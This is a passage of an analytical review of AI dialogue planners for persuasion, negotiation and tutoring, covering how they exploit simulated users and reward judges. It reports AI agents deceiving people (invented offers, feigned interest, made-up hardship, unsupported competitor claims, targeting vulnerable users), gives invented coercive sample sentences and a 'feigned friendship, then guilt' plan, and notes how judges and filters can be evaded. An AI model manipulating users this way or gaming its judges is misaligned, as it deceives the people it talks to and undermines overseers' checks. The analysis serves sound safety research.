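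A dialogue planner could use the same idea, but it would be less effective if the overrated moves are common ones. A penalty for unusual replies could catch a bizarre sentence that the judge overrates. It would probably miss ordinary guilt appeals, since people often make them and the backbone model was trained on many examples. Alternatively, the planner could score each act with several different simulators and use the lowest score. In the first worked example, adding a second simulator that correctly scored the pressuring act at 0.10 would lead the planner to choose the honest act. This would fail if the simulators all made the same mistake about people.

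### From single replies to conversations

With more computation, best-of-n scores more candidates, once each, while GDP-Zero mostly runs more evaluations of the same seven acts and the exchanges that might follow them. These extra evaluations reduce noise, so the winner's curse from random error can shrink as GDP-Zero searches longer, whereas it grows in best-of-n. The studies of best-of-n are therefore a better guide to NRPA-GD, which generates more conversations as it searches and keeps the best, than to GDP-Zero.

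A planner selects a reply on every turn of a conversation, so small changes could add up to a conversation that the unplanned model would almost never produce. If the planner chose the best of ten replies on each of eight turns, the bound on the divergence for the whole conversation would be eight times 1.40, or about 11.2. But the real person also replies after every turn, and the next search begins from what they wrote. If they object to a guilt appeal, the planner gets information that no single-reply experiment includes.

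In the single-reply studies, errors in judging quality can come only from the reward model. A dialogue planner also depends on a simulated user, and errors in the simulation change the conversation that the judge scores. When a real person writes something unlike the simulated users' messages, search relies on the simulator where it is probably least accurate. A trained network also has to handle the unfamiliar message, but it doesn't run new simulations to find the highest-scoring move.

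Reinforcement learning has less room to exploit a reward in PPDPP than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because PPDPP trains only the choice of dialogue act. Gao and colleagues trained the language model that wrote the replies, so it could learn any wording that the reward model overrated. GDP-Zero has some control over wording through response selection. That control may be a stronger reason than the amount of simulation to expect more exploitation from search, but the difference disappears when training also covers wording, as in CSTPO.

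## What do experiments show about planners exploiting simulated users?

Simulated users are usually easier to deal with than people, and agents can learn habits from one simulator that fail with another. The evidence comes mainly from trained agents that handle customer service, writing, editing and tutoring. It is only indirect evidence about persuasion and emotional support, and even less direct about tree search.

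### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, with 451 adults in the United States. The participants played customers with set goals, such as returning an air purifier, and the researchers collected three conversations for each of 165 airline and retail tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

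The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models raised its success rate above the human figure, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer suggests why:

| Share of the customer's turns that… | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| include a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
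| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, one person gave just a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, had to try again after an error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. When the agent looked up the wrong flight booking in another task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

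Customers generally want the agent to succeed, while donors and sellers have reasons to resist, so the gap may differ in size for persuasion. But if simulated sellers are as accommodating as simulated customers, a planner could win deals that real sellers would refuse.

The simulators also gave more generous ratings than people did. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1 scored it 1.11 points higher, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The higher ratings matter for emotional support, where the planner's reward depends on how the conversation felt. Deng and colleagues' judge agreed well with human annotators, but those annotators had only read the conversations, while the people in Zhou and colleagues' study rated conversations they had taken part in.

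Rewards that don't use an AI judge can be wrong too. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Telling a model to act more realistically doesn't reliably make it more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, these instructions cut the share of polite turns from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But they also raised the share of uncertain turns from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the simulated customer showed emotion less often. The simulator's score on an index of overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while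 groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in success rates on the same benchmark. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, it gives success rates of 82% to 84% when three leading models play the customer and 63.6% with people. However, Zhou and colleagues obtained exactly 63.6% with GPT-5.2, and if *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap comes from using a stronger agent. Simulators can also be too difficult. Two small Qwen models with no training as simulators lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

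### Higher rewards in training, worse results with a new simulator

The clearest sign of exploitation comes from *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. One agent trained with the customer's temperature set to 0.1, which makes its replies nearly repeatable, and another with it set to 1.0, which makes them vary. The experiment then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

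The agent with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards in training, and sooner. Its test score with DeepSeek-V3.2 also stayed high. With GPT-4.1, its score rose at first, peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps on retail tasks, and then dropped sharply. The agent with the more varied customer earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. Zeng and colleagues plot these scores without giving the values, so the exact size of the drop is unknown.

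Gao and colleagues also saw the training score rise while an independent score fell, but in their case the cause was a flawed reward model. LOGIGEN's reward depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state, not on an AI judge, so any exploitation must have worked through the simulated customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2.

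They infer this from the curves and show no conversations in which it happens. The agent may instead have become worse at handling unfamiliar customers after hundreds of steps with nearly identical ones, without learning any trick. Either explanation would produce the same curves and be bad for real users. Comparing conversations from before and after the peak could help tell the two explanations apart.

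The result is relevant to PPDPP, whose simulated users run at temperature zero and so are even more repeatable. PPDPP has fewer ways to adapt to them, because it learns only which act to choose and trains on 1,000 conversations. But Deng and colleagues' main tests used the simulator it was trained on, so they could not have revealed a decline like the one in LOGIGEN.

### Gains that disappear with people

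In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then tested the copies with people. One simulator was a Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection. The judges and training method were the same in each case.

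Before trying the assistants with people, Suh and colleagues tested each one with simulators it hadn't trained on. The table shows each assistant's gain over the untrained version, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Simulated user in the test | Gain after training with the role-playing simulator | Gain after training with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 12.0 | 21.6 |
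| Fine-tuned on human messages from a different period | 11.9 | 21.7 |

The two assistants looked equally good when tested with the role-playing user. With the fine-tuned users, the assistant trained on role-play lost about 40% of its gain, while the other lost none. In a related comparison, the gap between assistants widened as conversations with a fine-tuned user went on, but stayed about the same with a role-playing one. A short or easy test could therefore miss the problem.

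Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained on role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained on role-play 57.3% of the time.

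A gain of 20 points with one simulator therefore shrank to 12 with another and to nothing measurable with people. Part of the last drop may have causes other than the simulated user. The judges that scored the assistants in the simulator tests appear to be the same ones that rewarded them in training, so some of the 12 points could come from exploiting the judges. Changing the simulator but keeping the same judge can expose habits that suit only one simulated user, but not errors in the judge. The writing tasks were also narrower than the conversations used in training.

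More varied role-play helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when simulated conversations began with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the simulator received random personality instructions, such as being impatient. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. WildBench and that simulator's training data come from the same source, though from separate conversations, so this comparison may favour the fine-tuned simulator in a way that the study with people does not.

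A larger user simulator helped only when it had learned from human messages. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 67.9% to 75.0%. Using larger and newer models for role-play brought no clear improvement.

### Training simulators to behave more like people

Dialogue researchers were varying their simulated users before these experiments. TRIP, a 2024 planner, used varied simulated users for non-collaborative dialogue, in which the two sides want different things. Wang and colleagues note that it also takes each user's traits into account. TRIP's approach fits LOGIGEN's later finding that an agent trained with varied replies copes better with a new simulator. However, raising the temperature varies only how one model responds, while a population of simulated users can have different aims and reasons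 to refuse.

MIMESIS is a simulator that learns both from human conversations and from users' own explanations of why they sent each message. Reinforcement learning then trains it in 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as gradually changing its goal or refusing to answer clarifying questions. Phan and colleagues trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine other user models in eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

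It even outscored the other agent when GPT-5.6 played the user, by 31.1 to 26.9, although the other agent had trained with GPT-5.6's predecessor. This suggests that the advantage doesn't come simply from being tested on a user similar to the one in training. Phan and colleagues raised the average further, to 31.1, by adding a "coach", a language model that reads the simulated user's private thoughts and writes notes on how the agent could have replied better. The agent learns from these notes during training but doesn't see them afterwards. All nine test users were language models, so the results show that the agent's skills transfer between simulators. Suh and colleagues' study is better evidence about people.

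A closer match between simulator and user also has a mathematical justification. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that an agent's expected total reward with a simulator can differ from its expected total reward with real users by at most

R × (H·δ₀ + (H − 1)·δ₁ + … + 1·δ₍H₋₁₎)

- R is the largest possible reward for one turn.
- H is the number of turns.
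- δ₀, δ₁ and so on measure how far the simulator's probabilities for the next reply differ from a real user's, on average, at each turn.

Early errors have the largest weights because they can change everything that follows. The limit grows with the square of the conversation's length. With eight turns and an error of 0.05 at each, it is 36 × 0.05, or 1.8 times R. When the only reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the limit for the same eight turns falls to 0.4 times R and grows only in proportion to the length, like Liu and colleagues' bound for simulated negotiation. Most of the dialogue planners covered here are closer to this second case because their rewards depend mainly on the outcome.

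Wang and colleagues then trained a small Gemma model to tutor students in mathematics and to edit documents. They scored the editing with BLEU, which measures how much the final document overlaps with a reference version.

| Training | Mathematics: correct answers | Editing: BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| With an ordinary role-playing simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

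In mathematics, the difference between the two simulators is small compared with the variation between runs. But in editing, training with the ordinary simulator made the agent worse than no training at all. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary simulators accept bad work or reveal the answer too early. The simulated user could see the reference document, so the agent may have learned to rely on help that the test user didn't give.

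These results are weaker evidence about people than the paper's description of "human" behaviour suggests. According to its appendix, another language model, Qwen3-235B, generated the conversations used to calibrate the simulator and also played the user in the tests. The experiment shows that an agent does better when its training simulator resembles the test user, which would be true even if neither behaved like a person.

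A simulator can itself learn to exploit the reward used to train it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded simulators for replies that an AI judge couldn't distinguish from a real person's. In early experiments, the judge began rating some simulated replies as clearly more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward. In the final test on chat conversations, people shown a real reply and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real person's 57% of the time. However, a reply that seems human may not show how readily a real person would change their mind.

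### Perfect scores from a search planner

None of the agents in these experiments used search. The search planner NRPA-GD had a perfect success rate, which suggests it may be exploiting its simulated users, especially since it averaged only 1.03 turns in tutoring.

If Wang and colleagues used the same simulated student in both the search and the test, and its replies were repeatable, the planner could have found a first message that worked on that particular student and then sent it during the test.

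The scores don't prove that this happened. The exercises are short, so one good hint may be enough for many students. The tutor might also have given the answer, which would be poor teaching but wouldn't exploit an error in the simulator, since a real student could copy the answer too. Or the student model might answer correctly after almost any message because it can already use Italian, which would be a flaw in the test rather than a weakness the planner had learned to exploit.

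Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the first messages contained the translation and whether the same messages also worked on a different student model. They could also try the messages on people who don't know Italian, then give them a new sentence to see whether they had learned anything.

GDP-Zero came closer to such a test because it ran its search with ChatGPT as the simulated user and then talked with real people. But Yu and colleagues' automatic tests compared single replies, while their human study used a survey, so the two sets of results can't be used to measure how much of the planner's advantage was lost with real people.

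### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares a trained planner with a search planner that searches with one simulator and is tested on another. A direct test would use the same simulator for the search and the training. It would then evaluate both planners with that simulator, with one based on a different model, with one fine-tuned on human conversations, and with people.

Both planners should choose from the same acts and use the same language model to word their responses, with GDP-Zero's response selection turned off at first. The final score should come from something other than the judge used in planning, such as money actually donated or a translation the student produces alone.

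Equal computation is harder to define. Training PPDPP on 1,000 conversations of up to eight turns, with three language model calls per turn, takes at most 24,000 calls. With the same total, a search planner could make about 46 calls per turn over 130 test conversations of four turns each, more than the 30 that DPDP's search may need. Over 10,000 such conversations, it could make less than one call per turn. A fair study would therefore compare the planners both at equal total computation for a stated number of users and at equal computation per reply.

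It would also need a version with no planner, to show how much of any fall in performance is due to the new users being more difficult. These success rates are invented:

| Planner | Simulator A | New simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 58% | 45% |
| Trained | 80% | 75% | 52% |
| Search | 98% | 78% | 55% |

Here search's lead over the version with no planner falls from 38 points with simulator A to 10 with people, a drop of 28. The trained planner's lead falls from 20 points to 7, a drop of 13. Search benefited more from simulator A's peculiarities, but it still gets the best results with people. Reporting only the drop would make search look like the worse choice, and reporting only the final score would hide the exploitation.

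Repeating the test with 5, 50 and 500 search iterations would show whether more search makes the problem worse. If the score with simulator A kept rising while the score with people rose and then fell, the pattern would match that of the agent in LOGIGEN.

The part with people would be expensive because it would need many participants. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 55% from one of 45% takes about 390 people per planner, and distinguishing 55% from 52% takes about 4,300. Zhou and colleagues recommend making broad comparisons with simulators and then repeating a smaller, representative set of tasks with people. For planners, such a study could probably detect a large loss of advantage, but not a small difference between search and training.

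## Which planners have been seen to choose manipulative moves?

The most direct evidence on search comes from GDP-Zero's human study, in which people rated the search planner less manipulative and more convincing than two alternatives. Most reported manipulation comes from trained agents or from language models not optimised to bargain. But no study seems to have measured manipulation in a search planner and a trained planner side by side, so these results don't show which is more manipulative.

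### People's ratings of GDP-Zero

Yu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States, told them they were talking with a chatbot, and asked them to rate it afterwards. ChatGPT wrote the replies in all three versions of the chatbot, but each version chose the dialogue act differently. RAP followed rules based on expert knowledge. The second version used whichever act ChatGPT predicted was most likely, with the same prompt that supplies GDP-Zero's priors. The third was GDP-Zero, which uses search. Because the second version also chose an act before writing, comparing it with GDP-Zero shows what search adds.

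| Rating | GDP-Zero (40 surveys) | ChatGPT without search (35) | Expert rules (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Convincing (1–5) | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Increased intention to donate (1–5) | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Probability of donating (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The paper marks GDP-Zero's lower manipulation rating as significant at the 1% level, but doesn't name the test or specify which planners it compared. If the three groups were made up of different people, an ordinary t-test on the published averages gives weaker results, with p-values of about 0.04 against ChatGPT and 0.26 against the expert rules. The gap between GDP-Zero and ChatGPT is 0.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 1.30. The differences in the probability of donating could easily be due to chance.

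These figures exclude about half of the 216 respondents. Seventy-four never reached or finished the survey, and Yu and colleagues removed another 31 who couldn't say which charity the chatbot had discussed or who wrote fewer than three different sentences. Some people might well have left early because they felt pressured or were tired of waiting 36 seconds for each of GDP-Zero's replies. The paper doesn't break these losses down by chatbot.

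A survey can also miss successful deception. People can report that a chatbot made them feel guilty, but they are unlikely to object to a false claim they believed.

The acts each version chose may partly explain GDP-Zero's better rating. Over the whole conversation, ChatGPT without search favoured emotional appeals, while GDP-Zero balanced them with logical appeals. The version that used expert rules mostly asked people what they knew or thought about the charity. GDP-Zero also tended to ask for donations later.

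Its scoring may also have helped, because negative reactions and refusals lower the leaf value and so steer the search away from moves that the simulated persuadee dislikes. This works only to the extent that real people dislike the same moves. The good rating may not carry over to longer searches, which can find more of the simulator's errors.

The study supports the claim that a short search can make ChatGPT seem less manipulative. It included no planner trained by reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether PPDPP would have done better or worse.

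### Invented offers without any planner

A planner that relies on a language model starts with that model's tendencies. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied these tendencies in negotiations over a house listed at $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, with prompts similar to the instructions people had received in an earlier experiment.

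Some of the models invented outside offers, a tactic that makes a negotiator seem freer to walk away. Shah and colleagues report rates of 7% for o4-mini, 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people, but don't say whether these are shares of negotiations or of all labelled tactics. GPT-4.1 did the labelling, and human reviewers checked a sample with only moderate agreement, so the rates are rough and the difference between models and people may be due to chance.

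Invented offers appeared more often when the prompt left out the description of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby. A model with no real facts to argue from may make some up. This could happen when a planner picks an act like "hint at a price by comparison" from its list, because the act requires a comparison even when the model doesn't know of one.

An invented offer in a planned conversation is therefore weak evidence against the planner. Researchers would need to compare how often the same model invents offers with and without the planner.

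### Agents trained to bargain or to please

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early negotiation system for a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human negotiators. They then tried to improve it with reinforcement learning, with lookahead rollouts that simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, and with both together.

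Their agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up later as if making a concession. This is deception, though not coercion, and nobody programmed it. The paper describes it as a behaviour of its models in general and gives examples, but doesn't report how often each version did it, so we can't tell whether training, rollouts or the combination was responsible. The human negotiators that the network imitated may have used the same trick.

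In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to train policies that choose a buyer's emotions. They started with 20 policies, each a set of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states such as anger, sadness and happiness. Over five generations, they tested the policies in simulated negotiations, kept the best, and recombined or altered the rest. During a negotiation, the policy picks the buyer's next emotion, and the language model receives an instruction such as "You feel angry" and writes the message. PPDPP and its backbone model divide the work in much the same way.

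The reward is zero without a deal. Otherwise, leaving out a constant, it is

savings / (1 + log(rounds))

where savings is the share of the possible discount that the buyer obtained. With natural logarithms, a 40% saving after five rounds scores 0.153, and a ten-round negotiation would need a 51% saving to match it. Hurrying the seller therefore pays, and nothing in the formula penalises a false deadline.

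The evolved buyers saved more than buyers with a fixed emotion or none in all nine pairings of buyer and seller models. GPT-5-mini sellers tended to concede to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini-2.5-Pro sellers mostly resisted fixed emotions but still conceded more to the evolved buyers. Long and colleagues used the same sellers in training and testing, so the buyers may have learned what works on those models.

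The paper also says that the sellers learned to manipulate, for example by threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, or by making false claims about demand and the condition of the goods. However, only the buyers' emotions evolved, while the sellers were ordinary language models instructed to get the highest price they could. Their tactics are better seen as further examples of what models do without optimisation, though emotional buyers may have provoked them.

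The buyers' messages include manipulation too. In one transcript, a seller lists an old SUV at $3,000 and the buyer's target is $2,700. The buyer says $2,000 is all it has left after paying medical bills, and later agrees to $2,500. The published prompt template doesn't mention medical bills, so the buyer seems to have invented them to win sympathy. But the template includes the instruction to "use emotional tactics", which could produce such a plea without any evolution. Long and colleagues give examples instead of rates, so the effect of evolution on manipulation remains unknown.

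*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that training can produce manipulation. Reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users reliably taught language models to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

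This result limits the argument that training averages out rare errors in a simulator, because the models could identify vulnerable users. The models could also write whatever worked, whereas PPDPP's network could respond to such users only by choosing another act from its list.

One trained negotiator has since been deployed with real people. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone agent for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, that asks hotels to lower their room prices. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning to write the agent's replies. In a test of 9,653 real conversations, hotels agreed to 25.3% of its requests, versus 19.3% for the system already in use.

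The agent's instructions forbid it to make up information and state that it knows only the current and target prices. Yet in one reply showcased in the paper, the agent tells a hotel for video gamers that several similar hotels nearby have already cut their prices. The instructions give the agent no information about those hotels, though the claim may be true, since the platform takes competitors into account when it sets its targets.

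Training may have encouraged such claims. In one published training example, annotators preferred a reply arguing that nearby hotels are lowering prices over one that merely repeats the request. A model trained on such pairs could learn to give this reason whether or not it is true. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the agent made unsupported claims.

### From a harmless act to a coercive sentence

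GDP-Zero's only instruction for an emotion appeal is that the persuader uses an emotion appeal to convince the persuadee, so the language model's wording can be honest or coercive.

The prompt also includes an example conversation where the persuader makes an emotion appeal by saying that it usually donates to feel it has done its part. This claim would be false coming from a chatbot. Yu and colleagues left personal stories off the list of acts, but this example could reintroduce them as emotion appeals.

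In this invented example, GDP-Zero has stored three wordings of an emotion appeal and evaluated each equally often:

| Wording | Average simulated value |
|---|---|
| "Two dollars can help feed a child who has fled a war." | 0.30 |
| "Many of these children have lost their homes, and small gifts help." | 0.25 |
| "Could you live with yourself if a child went hungry because you refused?" | 0.50 |

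The emotion appeal averages 0.35. If a logical appeal averages 0.32, a long enough search will choose the emotion appeal, and response selection will send the third wording, which is coercive. Without that wording, the emotion appeal would average 0.275 and the search would choose the logical appeal. The coercive wording therefore affects which act the planner chooses as well as how the message reads.

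PPDPP chooses only the act, so it can't pick between the three sentences. But if the language model sometimes words an act coercively, training can still increase coercion by making the planner choose that act more often. The next table compares the two effects. It assumes that 10% of the model's emotion appeals are coercive and that a search planner always has three wordings to choose from.

| Planner | Turns with an emotion appeal | Coercive share of those appeals | Coercive share of all turns |
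|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Trained, uses the act twice as often | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Search, simulator scores coercion highest | 30% | 27% | 8% |
| Search, simulator scores coercion lowest | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Choosing the wording can therefore nearly triple the share of coercive sentences or almost eliminate them, depending on how the simulated person reacts. GDP-Zero's good ratings would fit the last row, although Yu and colleagues did not count coercive sentences. The published results for PPDPP show that training made it bargain harder, but not whether its messages became less honest.

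Google's planner for repeated negotiations gives search even more control over wording, because its five candidates are complete messages based on different strategies. In a separate test without the search, Liu and colleagues gave negotiators seven instructions, including one to fake desperation and one to insult the opponent. No instruction was best against every opponent.

This means begging or insults work only on some opponents. A search planner that models each opponent separately could therefore learn to use such tactics only on those it predicts will give in, much as Williams and colleagues' trained models targeted vulnerable users. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether their planner did this.

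Trained planners such as Fliggy's agent and CSTPO also control wording, so they too can learn to prefer a forceful sentence.

### Where a penalty or a ban can go

Developers can try to prevent manipulation at several points, but not all of them exist in both kinds of planner.

| Place | Search planner | Trained planner | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of acts | Yes | Yes | Coercive wording of the acts that remain |
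| Leaf value | Yes | No | Coercion that the judge misses or that raises the score by more than the penalty |
| Stored wordings | Yes, if it sends them unchanged | No | False claims that the checker can't verify |
| Training reward | Only for parts that are trained | Yes | Occasional coercive wording of a useful act |
| Final message | Yes | Yes | Pressure that builds up over several turns |

Banning acts is the simplest measure, but it fits the problem poorly. A ban on emotion appeals would rule out true stories about children in need. It would still allow a false deadline in a request to donate, or an invented offer in a price comparison.

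**Penalising the leaf value.** The search could use

v − λh

where v is the original leaf value, h is a judge's estimate of how coercive the planner's messages are, from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the example above, the coercive wording beats the best honest one by 0.20. If the judge always recognises coercion, λ must be more than 0.20 to reverse the order. If it recognises this sentence only 60% of the time, λ must be more than 0.33.

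Search will also tend to find types of coercion that the judge never recognises. Backpropagation also lowers the value of an honest opening if a simulated threat follows three turns later. The search may then reject that opening, even though the planner could have left out the threat later.

**Rejecting stored wordings.** GDP-Zero sends the user a sentence from its cache, so checking sentences before storing them would cover the exact words the user reads. In the example, rejecting the coercive sentence would also lower the emotion appeal's average, and the planner would choose the logical appeal. A planner that selects an act and then writes a new sentence lacks this protection, because the new sentence may differ from the ones it checked.

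**Penalising the training reward.** Fliggy's agent shows how such a penalty can work in practice. A preference model first scores each reply. A language model acting as judge then deducts points for breaking the company's rules, and automatic text checks contribute points of their own. When the preference score is positive, the final reward is

preference score × (1 + points / 100)

with the points limited to between −100 and 100. If the judge's deductions enter the formula unchanged, a reply with a preference score of 1.0 and a 20-point deduction receives 0.80. That still beats a reply that breaks no rules but has a preference score of 0.70. Deductions can cancel a positive score but never make it negative.

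The judge's penalties matter as much as the formula. The judge deducts five points if the agent keeps pushing for a lower price while ignoring a hotel manager's anger, but also if it fails to press a calm manager. The published rules include larger deductions for treating silence as consent and for offering services beyond the agent's role, but none for unsupported claims about competitors.

When Zeng and colleagues notice a failure, they revise the judge's instructions or add a text check, then continue training. This is quicker than collecting new preferences, but it corrects only the failures that someone has noticed. A search planner could apply a new rule from its next reply, without training.

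A training penalty for coercive sentences is imprecise when the planner chooses only the act and a language model writes the wording. Suppose that emotion appeals bring 0.05 more reward than logical appeals on average, and that a tenth of them are coercive. A penalty of 1 for each coercive sentence lowers their average reward by 0.10, so the network learns to avoid emotion appeals altogether. A penalty of 0.3 lowers it by only 0.03, so the network keeps using them, including the coercive tenth. The network can keep the honest appeals and drop the coercive ones only if the conversation so far predicts which wording the language model will produce.

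An output filter checks the exact words of the final message and works with either kind of planner. It can catch insults and open threats, but it may need private information to catch a lie. For example, it would need access to the SUV buyer's target of $2,700 to question the claim that $2,000 was all the buyer had. To detect feigned interest in a worthless item, it would need data on what each item was worth to the agent.

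Williams and colleagues used language models to remove problematic replies before training a model on the rest. This helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

A filter that reads one message at a time can also miss pressure that comes from repetition. It might approve five polite requests for a donation, even if the person refused the first four.

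## Does looking further ahead make coercive moves more attractive?

Looking further ahead can make coercion more or less attractive, depending on when the pressure works and whether the reward includes what happens afterwards. A planner that considers only the next reply will select pressure that works immediately. One that considers several turns may select honest persuasion instead, but it may also arrive at a slower form of manipulation. These conclusions follow from simple calculations. The experiments with dialogue planners covered here are weak evidence either way, because none of them changes only how far the planner looks ahead.

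### Four meanings of "horizon"

Four different things can limit how far ahead a planner looks:

- Tree depth is the number of the planner's own future acts in the search tree.
- Rollout length is the number of turns for which a simulated conversation continues.
- Discounting, or a cost per turn, lowers the value of success that comes later.
- The reward cutoff is the last event that can affect the reward, such as the moment when someone agrees to donate.

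These can differ in length. For example, a planner could simulate 20 turns but discount later turns so steeply that only the first few affect its choice.

| | GDP-Zero, ten iterations | NRPA-GD | PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | At most 9 acts, often far fewer | No tree | No tree |
| Rollout length | None beyond the leaf | Up to 10 turns | Up to 8 turns, in training only |
| Discount or turn cost | None | 0.001 per turn | γ of 0.999 and 0.1 per unfinished turn |
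| Reward cutoff | Answer to a hypothetical request | Goal or turn limit | Goal or turn limit |

A search planner doesn't necessarily look further ahead than a trained one. Only nine of GDP-Zero's ten iterations add an act to the tree. If the search uses seven of those to try each of the seven acts once, the remaining two can extend the tree to a depth of three at most.

The tree can grow deeper only if the search neglects most of its options. Suppose the priors from the earlier example apply at every node (10/22 for a logical appeal and 5/22 for an emotion appeal), every leaf has a value of 0.45, and ties go to the act with the larger prior. With the settings Yu and colleagues used with people, the search has simulated four logical appeals in a row by its fifth iteration, and it doesn't try a different opening act until the sixth.

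GDP-Zero's leaf value is also based only on the answer to an immediate request for a donation. It can reflect some early goodwill, but if an opening dialogue act helps only several turns later, the search has to reach those turns to count the benefit.

PPDPP's training gives the first dialogue act credit for results up to eight turns later. In this sense, it has a longer horizon than a shallow GDP-Zero search, even though it runs no simulations when in use.

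### The discount in PPDPP's formula

Deng and colleagues print the return for turn t as

Rₜ = the sum of γ^(T − t′) × r₍t′₎, for every turn t′ from t to the last turn, T

The usual exponent is t′ − t, which gives later rewards less weight. With the printed exponent, the final reward keeps its full weight and the earliest turn penalties shrink the most. The paper describes γ as discounting future rewards relative to immediate ones, which matches the usual formula, so the printed exponent may be a mistake.

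With a low γ, the difference would be large. Take a conversation that succeeds on its third turn, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1 for each of the two unfinished turns. If γ is 0.5, the usual formula gives the first act a return of

−0.1 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.10

and the printed one gives

−0.025 − 0.05 + 1 = 0.925

Under the printed formula, lowering γ makes a planner more patient, because it shrinks the penalties for waiting but not the final reward. It has the opposite effect under the usual formula.

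At PPDPP's actual γ of 0.999, both formulas give about 0.80, so discounting has almost no effect on PPDPP whichever version the training code uses. PPDPP is trained toward short conversations by a penalty for each turn.

### The preferred plan at different horizons

In this invented example, a persuader can follow one of three plans. A donation scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and ends the conversation, and each unfinished turn subtracts 0.1.

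- **Pressure:** The persuader invents a deadline and demands a donation at once. This succeeds on turn 1 with a probability of 0.4.
- **Honest rapport:** The persuader asks about the person's concerns, answers them truthfully and then requests a donation. This succeeds on turn 3 with a probability of 0.7.
- **Feigned friendship:** The persuader pretends to have a lot in common with the person, then makes them feel guilty about refusing a friend. This succeeds on turn 5 with a probability of 0.95.

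The table shows what each plan is worth to a planner that ignores everything beyond its horizon.

| Plan | Horizon of 1 turn | Horizon of 3 turns | Horizon of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | **0.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest rapport | −0.10 | **0.50** | 0.50 |
| Feigned friendship, then guilt | −0.10 | −0.30 | **0.55** |

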